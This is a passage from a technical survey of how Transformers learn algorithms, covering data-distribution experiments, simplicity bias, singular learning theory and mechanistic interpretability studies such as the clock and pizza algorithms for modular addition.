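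In Huang and colleagues' theorem, the penalty on position-dependent scores addresses this problem by discouraging attention between distant positions that never occur together in training, where the data don't constrain the scores. Ordinary training doesn't include this penalty, but Huang and colleagues observe that standard initial weights tend to keep its value bounded in wide networks.

Positional information can also be essential. C-RASP can express $(aa)^*$, the even-length strings of $a$'s, only with periodic relations. Huang and colleagues' theory therefore makes different predictions for networks with and without positional encodings.

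The theorem covers only Transformers with absolute positional encodings or none, so it doesn't apply to relative encodings. It guarantees success on tasks that have a C-RASP program, but it doesn't rule out success on other tasks. One-hop induction therefore doesn't contradict the theorem, though it is a counterexample to C-RASP as a general guide to what Transformers can learn.

### The same tasks in pretrained language models

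Altabaa and colleagues tested GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With reasoning disabled, the models met the threshold at size 128 on only two kinds of task. One was checking whether all the bits in a string are 1 or, in another version, whether any are. The other was edge existence, which the small Transformers had failed to learn from final answers alone.

The language models failed on MAJORITY and INDEX at that size, although much smaller Transformers had learned both. Since the architecture can compute both functions, the more likely causes are the training data, the way the models split text into tokens, and the need to learn many tasks at once. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these causes. The newest of the five models is from March 2026, so the results may not hold for later ones.

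With reasoning turned on, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks up to size 128, as one would expect from the theorems about chain of thought. The exceptions were balanced brackets, addition, and checking whether three chosen bits are all 1. The bracket task was unusually demanding because the model had to list every symbol that could legally follow each prefix, and a single mistake made the whole answer wrong. On addition, the model ran out of tokens before finishing its answer in 3% to 25% of responses, depending on the format.

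## Experiments that change the training data

Pretrained language models failed on MAJORITY at lengths where much smaller Transformers succeeded, and their training data are one possible reason. To measure the effect of data alone, an experimenter keeps the architecture and optimiser fixed and trains two networks on different distributions. Both networks are tested on inputs where the candidate functions disagree, such as 000 and 111 in the earlier choice between PARITY and MAJORITY.

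One training run per data distribution isn't enough, because the result can depend on the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the examples. Runs with different seeds give samples from $P_{\text{SGD}}(f \mid S)$, defined earlier. The experimenter also has to guess the candidate functions in advance, and the network may compute a function that isn't among them.

### Logic problems drawn in two ways

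*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses logic problems written in a fixed template. Each problem lists some facts, some rules such as "if smart and cautious, then sad", and a query, and the network has to predict whether the query follows from the facts and rules. Forward chaining solves every such problem by repeatedly applying all the rules whose conditions hold and adding their conclusions to the facts. The problems need between zero and six rounds of forward chaining.

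The network was BERT, a Transformer that Google introduced in 2018 and that has no causal mask. Zhang and colleagues first showed that BERT can express forward chaining by constructing weights that carry it out. The first layer parses the text and each later layer performs one round. With $n$ layers, the construction can handle up to $n-2$ steps of reasoning. The 12-layer version they built solved every problem up to depth 10.

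They then trained BERT in the ordinary way on two datasets of 560,000 problems each. For the "rule-first" dataset, they drew facts and rules at random and worked out whether the query followed. For the "label-first" dataset, they decided at random which statements were true and then drew facts and rules consistent with that choice. Every problem has a positive probability under both methods. The table gives test accuracy in per cent by reasoning depth:

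| Training data | Test data | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Rule-first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rule-first | Label-first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Label-first | Rule-first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
| Label-first | Label-first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |

The right answer to a problem doesn't depend on how someone drew it, so neither network had learned forward chaining. This seems odd, because each dataset's distribution covers the whole set of problems, and only one function has zero error on all of them. But a small error under one distribution $D$ can be a large error under another distribution $D'$:

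$$\text{err}_{D'}(\hat f) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\frac{D'(x)}{D(x)}\,\mathbb{1}\big[\hat f(x) \text{ is wrong}\big]\right]$$

At depth 6, the network trained on rule-first problems got 4.5% of rule-first problems wrong and 42.7% of label-first problems wrong. Problems it couldn't solve are therefore more than nine times as common under label-first sampling.

Zhang and colleagues traced part of the failure to the number of rules. Adding a rule cannot make a provable statement unprovable, so problems with more rules are more likely to have the answer "true". This is the answer to 92.7% of rule-first problems with 80 rules. The researchers removed this correlation for problems with up to 80 rules by discarding examples, while keeping the dataset's size and distribution of rule counts the same. The original network's accuracy at depth 6 fell to 88.3% on the balanced problems, which suggests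 that it had relied on the rule count. A new network trained on the balanced data reached 68.1% on label-first problems at that depth, up from 57.3%.

Only the data changed, so the data must account for the improvement, but most of the gap remained. The number of facts and the average length of the rules also carry information about the answer. Balancing them along with the rule count, even for a single combination of values, would take at least 55.6 times as many raw examples. Training on both datasets together didn't solve the problem either. The resulting network scored 55.2% at depth 6 on a variant of the label-first problems with more alternative proofs.

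Zhang and colleagues conclude from these results that learning to reason from data is difficult in general. Their evidence comes from one architecture, which had to answer in a single pass and received no supervision on the intermediate rounds. The theorems about chain of thought give some reason to expect better results when a model trains on each step.

### Linear and hierarchical grammar

In the logic experiment, the correct function was the only one with zero error. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) instead deliberately used ambiguous training data. Its networks had to turn statements into questions by moving an auxiliary verb to the front. A linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, while a hierarchical rule, which is correct in English, moves the auxiliary of the main clause. The two rules give the same question for "My unicorn does move the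 dogs that do wait", but for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the linear rule produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

All the training questions were ambiguous. Qin and colleagues varied a second set of examples, in which the network only had to repeat a statement. Some statements were centre-embedded, with a clause between the subject and its verb, as in "the unicorn that doesn't sing". Others were right-branching, with any extra clause at the end. The researchers trained six-layer Transformers from 50 random seeds on each dataset, and every network scored 100% on new ambiguous questions.

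On the unambiguous questions, all 50 networks trained without centre-embedded statements to copy failed to learn the hierarchical rule, while networks given only centre-embedded statements to copy strongly favoured it. Copying a sentence never involves moving a verb, so the extra data changed how the networks formed questions without including any examples of the disputed kind. Qin and colleagues propose that, to predict the verb in a centre-embedded sentence, a network has to connect it to a subject that may be any number of words back, and that a tree does this more efficiently than a rule about neighbouring words. The accuracy scores fit this explanation but don't show how the networks represented the sentences.

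A second task, which gave similar results, had the networks change past-tense verbs to the present, so they had to choose between, say, "smile" and "smiles". The linear rule makes the verb agree with the nearest noun, and the hierarchical rule makes it agree with the subject. When 5% of the training sentences were centre-embedded, most networks scored below chance on right-branching test sentences where the rules disagreed. As that share rose to 50%, most networks came to succeed on both kinds of sentence.

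Mixed data made the outcome depend on the random seed. In the question-formation task, when a tenth of the copied statements were right-branching and the rest centre-embedded, some networks settled on the hierarchical rule and others on the linear one. Still others kept switching between the rules, and their accuracy on unambiguous questions swung up and down throughout training while their accuracy on ambiguous ones stayed perfect. The runs that settled ended with close to 0% or 100% accuracy on unambiguous questions, so an average of 50% over them would not describe any individual network.

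The variety of sentence structures mattered as well as their type. Qin and colleagues counted the different syntax trees among 50,000 centre-embedded statements. With fewer than five trees, the networks applied the hierarchical rule only to structures they had seen in training. Between five and 20 trees, training was unstable, and with 50 or more the networks reliably learned the general rule. (The number of distinct training tasks matters in a similar way for in-context regression.) Variety also helped networks learn the linear rule. When 99% of the statements were right-branching, they committed to that rule only if the remaining 1% were varied enough.

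### Memorised labels and labels in the prompt

*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, by Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), tests whether Transformers use information in their weights or in the prompt. The researchers showed 12-layer Transformers eight images of handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and then a ninth image to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could memorise it. In "bursty" sequences, the ninth character also appeared three times among the first eight, so a network could instead find a match and copy its label, which is a form of in-context learning.

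Two tests measured copying and memory separately. The copying test used new characters and assigned them the labels 0 and 1 at random in every sequence, so the model could not answer from memory. The memory test used familiar characters, but the ninth did not appear among the first eight, so the model could not copy its label from earlier in the sequence.

As the share of bursty sequences rose, copying improved and memory got worse. With that share fixed at 90%, increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, and then to 12,800 by rotating and flipping the images, had the same effect. Giving each character several possible labels also encouraged copying. More surprisingly, using 20 drawings of each character instead of one did too. The variation made both strategies harder, but it hurt memory more.

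Most of these networks could either memorise characters or copy labels, but not both. Chan and colleagues obtained both abilities by making some characters much more common than others, with the frequency of the $r$-th most common character proportional to $1/r^{\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 0$, every character was equally rare and the networks only copied. With $\alpha = 1$, they memorised the ten most common characters and could still copy labels for new ones. Larger exponents weakened copying. Word frequencies in natural languages also have an exponent close to 1, but Chan and colleagues caution that the best value may depend on the training setup.

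These tests measure each ability separately, so they don't show which one a network uses when the two conflict. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, added a test for that. They trained two-layer Transformers without MLPs on sequences with two labelled images of characters and a third to label, which always matched one of the first two. Suppose character X has the label 24 in training and Y has 25. The "flip" test swaps these labels in the prompt and then shows another X. The network answers 25 if it copies from the prompt and 24 if it relies on its weights.

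Early in training the networks copied labels from the prompt, and later they followed the trained labels. By then they scored 98.7% when the correct label was in the prompt but attached to the wrong image, and little better than chance when it was missing. They were using their weights to choose between the labels in the prompt, a mixed strategy that Singh and colleagues call context-constrained in-weights learning. Chan and colleagues' pair of tests would not have revealed this strategy, because a network that uses it fails both.

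The two strategies competed, but the mixed one also helped copying to develop. Singh and colleagues trained networks on data with new random labels in every sequence, so that only copying could work, and the networks struggled to learn it. Networks learned it quickly when given the second-layer weights of a network that had already converged on the mixed strategy. Both strategies use the second layer to fetch a label from the prompt, and they differ mainly in the first layer. Copying was therefore easier to learn from ordinary data, which both strategies fit, than from data designed to require it.

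Singh and colleagues reproduced this pattern in a small mathematical model with four vectors. Vectors $b$ and $c$ stand for the shared parts, $a$ for the part that only copying needs, and $d$ for the part that only the mixed strategy needs. Stars mark the correct values:

$$\begin{aligned}
E_{\text{copy}} &= \|a^* \otimes b^* \otimes c^* - a \otimes b \otimes c\|^2 \\
E_{\text{mixed}} &= \|d^* \otimes b^* \otimes c^* - d \otimes b \otimes c\|^2 \\
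\mathcal{L} &= (E_{\text{copy}} + \mu)\,E_{\text{mixed}} + \alpha\,\|a \otimes d\|^2
\end{aligned}$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the next, so a strategy works only when it has all three of its parts. The last term penalises having $a$ and $d$ at once. In the simulation, $a$ has 20 entries and $d$ has 160, which makes $d$ slower to learn. Gradient descent learns $a$ first, but with $\mu > 0$ perfect copying still leaves some loss, so $d$ eventually replaces $a$, which returns to zero. With $\mu = 0$, copying would remain the learned strategy.

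Singh and colleagues made copying easier in a real network, to bring $\mu$ closer to zero, by using exactly the same drawing for the final image and its match. Copying then persisted to the end of training. It also persisted in a 12-layer network, although its comparison run on ordinary data had not completely lost the ability to copy when training stopped.

### Which patterns Transformers learn first

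Singh and colleagues' networks changed strategy while the data stayed the same. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, looked for a regular order in what Transformers learn from text. A distributional simplicity bias is a tendency to learn simple approximations of the data's distribution before more complex ones. Rende and colleagues measure complexity by the number of tokens in an interaction, called its order. For example, the strings 000, 011, 101 and 110 have an interaction of order three. Any two bits take all four combinations equally often, so knowing one bit doesn't help predict another, but knowing two determines the third.

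To find out when a network learns interactions of each order, Rende and colleagues built "clones", imitation datasets that contain interactions only up to a chosen order. They made each clone with a simplified Transformer that predicts a masked word from the others. Its attention weights depend only on position, and it squares the values between layers. With one layer, each of the other words contributes separately to the prediction, so the model captures only pairs. With a second layer, the squaring multiplies the contributions of two words, so the model can capture interactions among those two and the masked word. Each further layer doubles the number of words in a product, so $n$ layers reach order $2^{n-1}+1$. The researchers trained versions with two, four and six layers on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, which gave limits of 3, 9 and 33.

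They then took 620 real passages and repeatedly masked one word, drew a replacement from the simplified model, and accepted or rejected it by a standard sampling rule. After 20 passes through every passage, the text reflected the simplified model's statistics. The third-order clone contains phrases such as "hungry lion the with not could play". As a check, they continued one clone to 70 passes, and a separate Transformer's loss on it hardly changed.

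Finally, they trained an ordinary four-layer BERT on the real stories and measured its loss on each clone during training. The loss on the third-order clone changed little after about 10,000 steps, which suggests that BERT had stopped learning third-order patterns by then. The loss on the ninth-order clone levelled off after about 30,000 steps, and the loss on the 33rd-order clone was still falling at 100,000. The later progress on real text must therefore have come largely from higher-order patterns. Rende and colleagues found a similar progression on Wikipedia text and in a two-layer model trained to predict the next token.

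The method depends on the quality of the clones. Rende and colleagues acknowledge that their samples may contain correlations left over from the real passages where sampling started. The number of layers also sets only an upper limit on the order of interactions, so a six-layer clone may not contain many of order 33. These problems affect the exact orders more than the general finding, because experiments on artificial data gave the same sequence. The highest interaction in that data had order four, and the test loss of a three-layer network paused at the lowest value possible using only pairs, then at the lowest value possible with triples, before falling further.

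### Data, order and architecture

A network that forms questions by the linear rule may do so because most of its training sentences were right-branching, because training stopped before it reached the hierarchical rule, or because its architecture favours the linear rule. A single test score can't show which of these is the cause. Researchers studying question formation have blamed each in turn. According to Qin and colleagues, two groups concluded in 2021 and 2022 that Transformers tend to generalise linearly. In 2023 Shikhar Murty and colleagues found that Transformers could learn the hierarchical rule if trained for much longer. In 2024 Kabir Ahuja and colleagues added that learning it required a language-modelling objective.

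Qin and colleagues used one type of Transformer and the language-modelling objective throughout, so their results show that data make a difference in that setting but don't refute these explanations. Thomas McCoy and colleagues had already found that networks with a built-in tree structure consistently generalise hierarchically, so a strong enough architectural bias can have the same effect as training on centre-embedded sentences.

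An experimenter can measure an architecture's own effect by holding the data fixed and changing the network. Chan and colleagues trained two kinds of recurrent network, which process a sequence one item at a time, on the same character sequences as the transformers. They matched the networks' depth, width and parameter count, and tried many training settings. The recurrent networks never rose above chance on the copying test. Transformers also failed to copy when the data lacked burstiness or had too few characters. Copying therefore required both the architecture and the data, so it makes little sense to attribute a percentage of it to each.

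The order of learning has causes of its own, since the stories contain high-order patterns from the first step. Rende and colleagues analysed a two-layer version of their simplified model that predicts token $x_0$ from the others. Write $A^{(1)}$ and $A^{(2)}$ for the attention weights of the two layers. The rate of change of a first-layer weight is

$$\dot A^{(1)}_{kl} \;\propto\; A^{(2)}_{0k}\, x_l\, \lambda_k, \qquad \lambda_k = \sum_m A^{(1)}_{km} x_m$$

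If all the weights start at zero, then $\lambda_k = 0$ and the first layer doesn't change. The second layer can still learn pairwise interactions, because a skip connection passes the input to it directly. The architecture and the initial weights therefore make the model learn pairwise interactions first. Whether it then learns anything more depends on the data. On Gaussian data, which have only pairwise interactions, the first layer stays unused, while third-order correlations can make small first-layer weights grow.

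The order of the training data can also change the function that a network ends up with. Singh and colleagues trained networks on data that only the mixed strategy could fit, then switched them to ordinary data at different times. Networks switched early developed copying for a while, but those switched after the mixed strategy had formed never did.

### What near-equal loss leaves open

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues argue in *Position* (2024) that a low test loss can't explain the abilities that make language models interesting. The loss weights each sequence by its probability, so it doesn't constrain how a model continues a prompt that never occurs. In their example language, each string has some number of $a$'s followed by the same number of $b$'s. These strings obey two rules: the counts match, and no $a$ follows a $b$. The prompt $abaa$ breaks the second rule, but a model could still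 make the counts match by adding two $b$'s.

Reizinger and colleagues trained Transformers on this language and gave them eight-token prompts that broke the second rule. On average over 20 seeds, 43.7% of the models' completions obeyed the first rule. Two other sets of models were trained with an extra term that rewarded or discouraged such completions. They reached the same test loss but behaved very differently on the prompts that broke the second rule.

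Few prompts have zero probability in real text, so the argument must also cover rare prompts. Reizinger and colleagues consider an idealised model that learns from examples in its prompt. They prove that, for any tolerance $\varepsilon$, a second model can be within $\varepsilon$ of the first in average log-loss but give the wrong answer on a sufficiently long prompt of examples. They construct this model by changing the first model's top answer on a few such prompts, whose total probability approaches zero as they get longer.

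Ordinary training also produces alternative models like these, which so far have existed only on paper or after deliberate interference. With mixed sentence types, Qin and colleagues' networks learned opposite rules from the same data, with perfect accuracy on ambiguous questions in every run. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a model with small errors on one distribution still failed almost completely on another, even though every problem had a positive probability. Reizinger and colleagues in effect accept that ordinary training might never produce the alternative models, since they attribute the 43.7% to inductive bias. That attribution is the weaker part of their argument because the baseline is an untrained network, which scores zero, so the comparison doesn't separate the architecture's preference from what the network learned about matching counts from the data.

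Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, agree that networks with equal loss can behave differently, and propose a theory of which one training will favour. Their interest is in AI alignment, because developers try to give models the intended goals mainly by choosing training data. In their view, the data determine the shape of the loss over the space of weights, and this shape determines which internal structures develop. They rely on singular learning theory, the work of the statistician Sumio Watanabe. It concerns a Bayesian learner with $n$ training examples. Let $u$ and $v$ be two solutions with average losses $\ell_n(u)$ and $\ell_n(v)$. The log-odds that the learner favours the region around $u$ are approximately

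$$\log \frac{p_n(u)}{p_n(v)} \approx n\,\big[\ell_n(v) - \ell_n(u)\big] + \big[\lambda(v) - \lambda(u)\big]\log n$$

The number $\lambda$, called the local learning coefficient, is lower for simpler solutions, which lie in flatter minima. Suppose $u$'s loss is 0.01 higher than $v$'s, but its coefficient is 10 lower. With 1,000 examples, the formula gives $-10 + 69 = 59$, so the learner strongly favours $u$, which is simpler but less accurate. With 20,000 examples, it gives $-200 + 99 = -101$, so the learner favours $v$. If the losses are equal, the first term is zero, and the learner favours the simpler solution by a margin that grows with the number of examples.

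The main difficulty, as with Kövér and colleagues' theorem, is that gradient descent isn't exactly Bayesian. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues concede this, though they cite experiments in which the theory was a useful guide. Mingard's comparison of trained and randomly drawn networks also supports a link between gradient descent and Bayesian inference. But the formula doesn't include the path training takes through the weights, and some outcomes depend on that path. When Singh and colleagues removed the mixed strategy from the data, training took far longer to find copying, even though it was the only good solution left. A ranking of solutions also doesn't explain why training in Qin and colleagues' experiments led to the linear rule with one seed and the hierarchical rule with another.

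A 2026 result connects data to weights through gradient descent itself. Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, analyse Transformers without MLPs that learn to predict the next token, starting from very small weights. After $s$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, the output matrix is approximately $s\eta B$, where

$$B_{ij} = P(i)\,P(j \mid i) - \frac{P(i)}{|V|}$$

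Here $P(i)$ is the frequency of token $i$ in the training text, $P(j \mid i)$ is how often token $j$ follows it, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The matrix is a table of which tokens follow which. The value matrices grow in proportion to $\eta^2$ and combine this table with another that records which tokens occur earlier in the same text. The attention matrices grow in proportion to $\eta^4$. Since $\eta$ is small, the network first learns which token tends to come next and later learns where to attend. This is broadly consistent with the order Rende and colleagues found.

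The theorem covers only a very short period of training, at most $\tfrac{5}{8}\sqrt{T}$ steps for sequences of $T$ tokens, or 20 steps for 1,024 tokens. Im and colleagues report that the formulas still match the trained weights after that, and that the same features correlate with the behaviour of a practical language model. But during the period the theorem covers, every layer has approximately the same weights, so the theorem can't explain how layers come to do different jobs.

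## Working out the algorithms of small trained Transformers

When a network's layers do different jobs, researchers can try to work out what each layer does from the vectors passed between layers. The most complete accounts are of small Transformers trained on one mathematical task, because researchers can list plausible algorithms for such a task in advance.

### Testing an algorithm by intervention

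A network that adds three numbers could add the first two and then the third, or the last two and then the first. The two algorithms always give the same answer and differ only in the intermediate sum, so checking the answers can't show which one the network uses.

To test the first algorithm, a researcher picks out the activations (the numbers the network computes during a run) that supposedly hold the sum of the first two inputs. She runs the network on (1, 2, 3) and on (4, 5, 9), then repeats the first run with those activations copied from the second. The answer should change from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12 if they hold the sum of the first two numbers, or to 1 + 14 = 15 if they hold the sum of the last two.

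Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention. It is the same test as the earlier one for a MAJORITY head. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that have the predicted effect:

$$\text{IIA} = \Pr_{x,\,x'}\big[\,T(x;\; h \leftarrow h(x')) = A(x;\; v \leftarrow v(x'))\,\big]$$

Here $T$ is the network's answer, $A$ is the algorithm's answer, $v$ is one of the algorithm's intermediate variables, and $h$ is the set of activations that supposedly hold it.

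Causal scrubbing swaps activations in ways that should make no difference. If the activations depend only on the sum of the first two numbers, the researcher can copy them from a run on (2, 1, 7) into the run on (1, 2, 3), and the answer should still be 6. Ablation, a cruder method, deletes or overwrites a component to test whether the network needs it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls a circuit necessary for a behaviour if removing it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour when the rest of the network carries activations from a corrupted input. Few circuits are small, necessary and sufficient at once, and a typical one explains 60% to 80% of the variation in behaviour.

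### Modular addition as rotation

Addition modulo $P$ wraps around at $P$, as hours do on a clock, so $8 + 6 = 2$ modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer Transformer with four attention heads, 512 MLP units and no layer normalisation on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113. It learned to answer the remaining sums almost perfectly.

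The network places each number on a circle and adds angles. For a frequency $w = 2\pi k/113$, where $k$ is a whole number, it relies on three identities:

$$\begin{aligned}
\cos w(a+b) &= \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb \\
\sin w(a+b) &= \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb \\
\cos w(a+b-c) &= \cos w(a+b)\cos wc + \sin w(a+b)\sin wc
\end{aligned}$$

The last expression is the score for the candidate answer $c$, and it is largest when $c$ is the correct sum.

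| Part of the network | What it does |
|---|---|
| Embedding matrix | Turns $a$ and $b$ into sines and cosines |
| Attention and MLP layers | Multiply these to get $\cos w(a+b)$ and $\sin w(a+b)$ |
| Output matrices | Combine the results into a score for every $c$ |

Attention can help with the multiplication because a head multiplies each token's value vector by a weight that also depends on the tokens. The final step is linear because $\cos wc$ and $\sin wc$ are fixed numbers that the output matrices can store.

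For example, on a twelve-hour clock with $k = 1$, the number 8 is at 240°, with cosine −0.5 and sine −0.87, and 6 is at 180°, with cosine −1 and sine 0. The first two identities give a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87 for the sum, which is the point at 60°, the position of 2. The score is 1 for the answer 2, 0.87 for 1 and 3, and −1 for 8.

With 113 numbers on one circle, the correct answer would score 1 and the closest wrong answer 0.998. The network widens this margin by adding the scores from five circles, with frequencies $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer about 2.6, because an answer that is close on one circle is usually far off on another.

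Nanda and colleagues found these frequencies in the weights, then tested whether the network uses the algorithm. Replacing 433 of the 512 MLP units with simple products of sines and cosines raised the loss by only 3%. If the network uses the algorithm, its output matrices should use just ten directions in the MLP's activations, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping only those directions halved the loss, while deleting them raised it to 5.27, worse than random guessing. The formula for the scores accounts for 95% of their variance, which leaves some of the network's computation unexplained.

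Finding an algorithm like this depends on choosing the right mathematical description. Networks also learn multiplication modulo a prime, but earlier analyses found that they used nearly every frequency, which suggested a different and less interpretable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that so many frequencies appeared because those analyses used the wrong kind of Fourier transform. The network uses discrete logarithms to turn multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, every non-zero number is a power of 3, so multiplying two numbers adds their exponents. Since $2 = 3^2$ and $4 = 3^4$, their product is $3^6$, which is 1. After sorting the numbers by their exponents, the researchers again found a few clear frequencies.

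### A second algorithm for the same sums

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call Nanda and colleagues' method the clock algorithm and show that training can also produce a different algorithm. They trained one-layer Transformers on addition modulo 59. In one version they held all the attention weights equal, so attention could add the two embeddings but not multiply them. The network still learned the task, and its embeddings still formed circles.

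It used the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle:

$$\tfrac12(\mathbf{E}_a + \mathbf{E}_b) = \cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\; \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big)$$

On the clock face, the midpoint of 8 and 6 lies at 210°. Doubling this angle gives 420°, or 60°, which is again the position of 2. The midpoint of 1 and 1 lies at 30°, on the same line through the centre. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, and the regions around these lines resemble slices of a pizza. The MLP can roughly double the angle because $|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$, and ReLU units compute absolute values easily.

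The two algorithms give different scores:

$$\text{clock: } \cos w(a+b-c) \qquad\qquad \text{pizza: } \Big|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big| \cos w(a+b-c)$$

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, which is zero for numbers directly opposite each other on the clock. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is at the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the pizza algorithm can't distinguish the two pairs, although their sums are 8 and 10. On a 59-hour clock no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs are still hard. The network compensates by using several circles. With only one circle left in its embeddings it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three it got 91.4%.

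Researchers can also use the extra factor to tell the algorithms apart. In the network with equal attention weights, the score of the correct answer depended strongly on $a - b$. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in that network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

Zhong and colleagues mixed ordinary attention weights with constant ones in varying proportions to find out what determines which algorithm a network learns. Networks with more ordinary attention tended to learn the clock algorithm, and those with less tended to learn the pizza algorithm. Wider networks needed a larger share of ordinary attention to learn the clock algorithm. They suggest this is because added width improves the linear layers more than it improves attention.

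This division covers only networks whose embeddings formed nearly perfect circles, which were 34% of the one-layer networks and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others placed numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left these networks' algorithms for future study. The clock and pizza algorithms also have much in common, since both work with angles on circles. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) looks for a more abstract algorithm behind such differences. So the number of algorithms depends partly on how much detail the description includes.

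### Two ways to track shuffles

Networks also learn different algorithms for tracking a series of shuffles. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to give the arrangement of three or five objects after each of 100 shuffles. Most of the experiments used Pythia, a family of openly available language models.

Li and colleagues began with four candidate algorithms. A sequential algorithm applies one shuffle per layer. A parallel algorithm uses a fixed number of layers for any length, which is possible for three objects. The associative algorithm combines neighbouring shuffles, as in the logarithmic-depth construction described earlier, and needs seven layers for 100 shuffles. The parity-associative algorithm first works out whether the arrangement is an even or odd number of swaps away from the original order, which rules out half of the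 arrangements. It then combines neighbouring shuffles to find the right one among the rest.

Each algorithm should produce a different pattern when activations are restored after a change to the input. The researchers changed the first shuffle, which changed the final answer. They then restored the original activations at one layer, for all positions up to some point, and measured how much this recovered the original answer. In the associative algorithm, information about the first shuffle travels twice as far in each successive layer, so recovering the answer should require restoring exponentially longer stretches in deeper layers. The parity-associative algorithm should also have a region where restoring the activations recovers the rest of the answer but not its parity.

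Some models showed the first pattern and others the second. Results from probes, small classifiers trained to read a variable from the activations, matched this division. In the second group, probes could read the parity from early layers, but in the first group they could read it only from the last layer or not at all. Li and colleagues found no sign of the sequential algorithm or the parallel one, even for three objects, where a fixed-depth solution exists. They caution that the patterns are necessary but not sufficient evidence for an algorithm, because a real network may also use features that the candidate algorithm leaves out.

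The parity step is PARITY applied to the odd shuffles, and the models learned it at lengths up to 100. This seems to conflict with the failures on PARITY in earlier sections. One difference is that these models were given the correct answer after every shuffle during training, so they could learn short cases before long ones.

Changing only the order of the training data could change which algorithm a model learned. Across many runs, architecture and starting weights affected this more than model size did. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative and parity-associative algorithms. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they had already trained on text, and the parity-associative one if they started from random weights.

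Li and colleagues could also steer which algorithm a model learned by first training it on another task. Models that first learned to predict parity went on to learn the parity-associative algorithm, including pretrained Pythia models that would otherwise have learned the associative one. Randomly initialized models always learned the associative algorithm if they first learned to predict the next shuffle in sequences with uneven, topic-like statistics. Training them first on shuffles drawn uniformly at random had no such effect.

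### Why an attention pattern can mislead

Researchers often begin with simple methods, such as plotting where each head attends, which are less demanding than interventions. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach on balanced brackets of several types with a limit on nesting depth. The textbook algorithm keeps a stack of unmatched opening brackets, and the most recent one determines which closing bracket can come next. A head that attends to that bracket would look like a stack, and Ebrahimi and colleagues had reported such heads in 2020.

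Wen and colleagues prove that a network doesn't need one. They study two-layer Transformers whose first layer passes on only the type and nesting depth of each bracket. Let $s$ be the total contribution of one matched pair to the second layer's attention output, and let $v$ be the contribution of everything else. Adding a matched pair never changes which bracket can close next, so the network must still work after $\beta$ extra pairs. Layer normalisation with $\varepsilon = 0$ then gives, up to a constant factor,

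$$\frac{v + \beta s}{\|v + \beta s\|} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{s}{\|s\|} \quad \text{as } \beta \to \infty$$

unless $s = 0$. If $s$ is not zero, the matched pairs eventually drown out the information about unmatched brackets. Perfect performance at every length therefore requires each matched pair to cancel out, and under mild conditions some network that satisfies this requirement does solve the task.

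Many attention patterns allow the cancellation. One is equal attention to every position, which the earlier C-RASP program for brackets also uses, and a plot of a head with this pattern would not show a stack. For example, after "[", the round brackets cancel, leaving the square one and its depth. The MLP can then compute that a square bracket has to close next.

Trained networks varied almost as much as the theorem allows. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer, one-head networks from 40 random starting points, and all of them predicted the closing bracket with at least 97% accuracy. They compared two networks' attention patterns by summing the squared differences of their entries. On one test string, the average difference was 2.27 without positional encodings and 2.20 with them, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. When they fixed the first layer to a simple code for type and depth, the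 average fell to 0.24, so much of the variation came from the first layer's output. Even then, other codes and learning rates led to different patterns.

Inspecting a single weight matrix can also mislead. Wen and colleagues prove that pruning a large random Transformer can approximate either of two smaller Transformers that compute different functions, with a chosen weight matrix identical in both approximations. These results don't count against work like that of Nanda and colleagues, who follow a computation through the whole network and test their account of it.

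### When several explanations pass the same test

Testing the whole network may still leave more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many explanations meet the field's standards, using multilayer perceptrons without attention that were small enough to check every candidate. The main example has two hidden layers of three units each and computes XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two input bits is 1.

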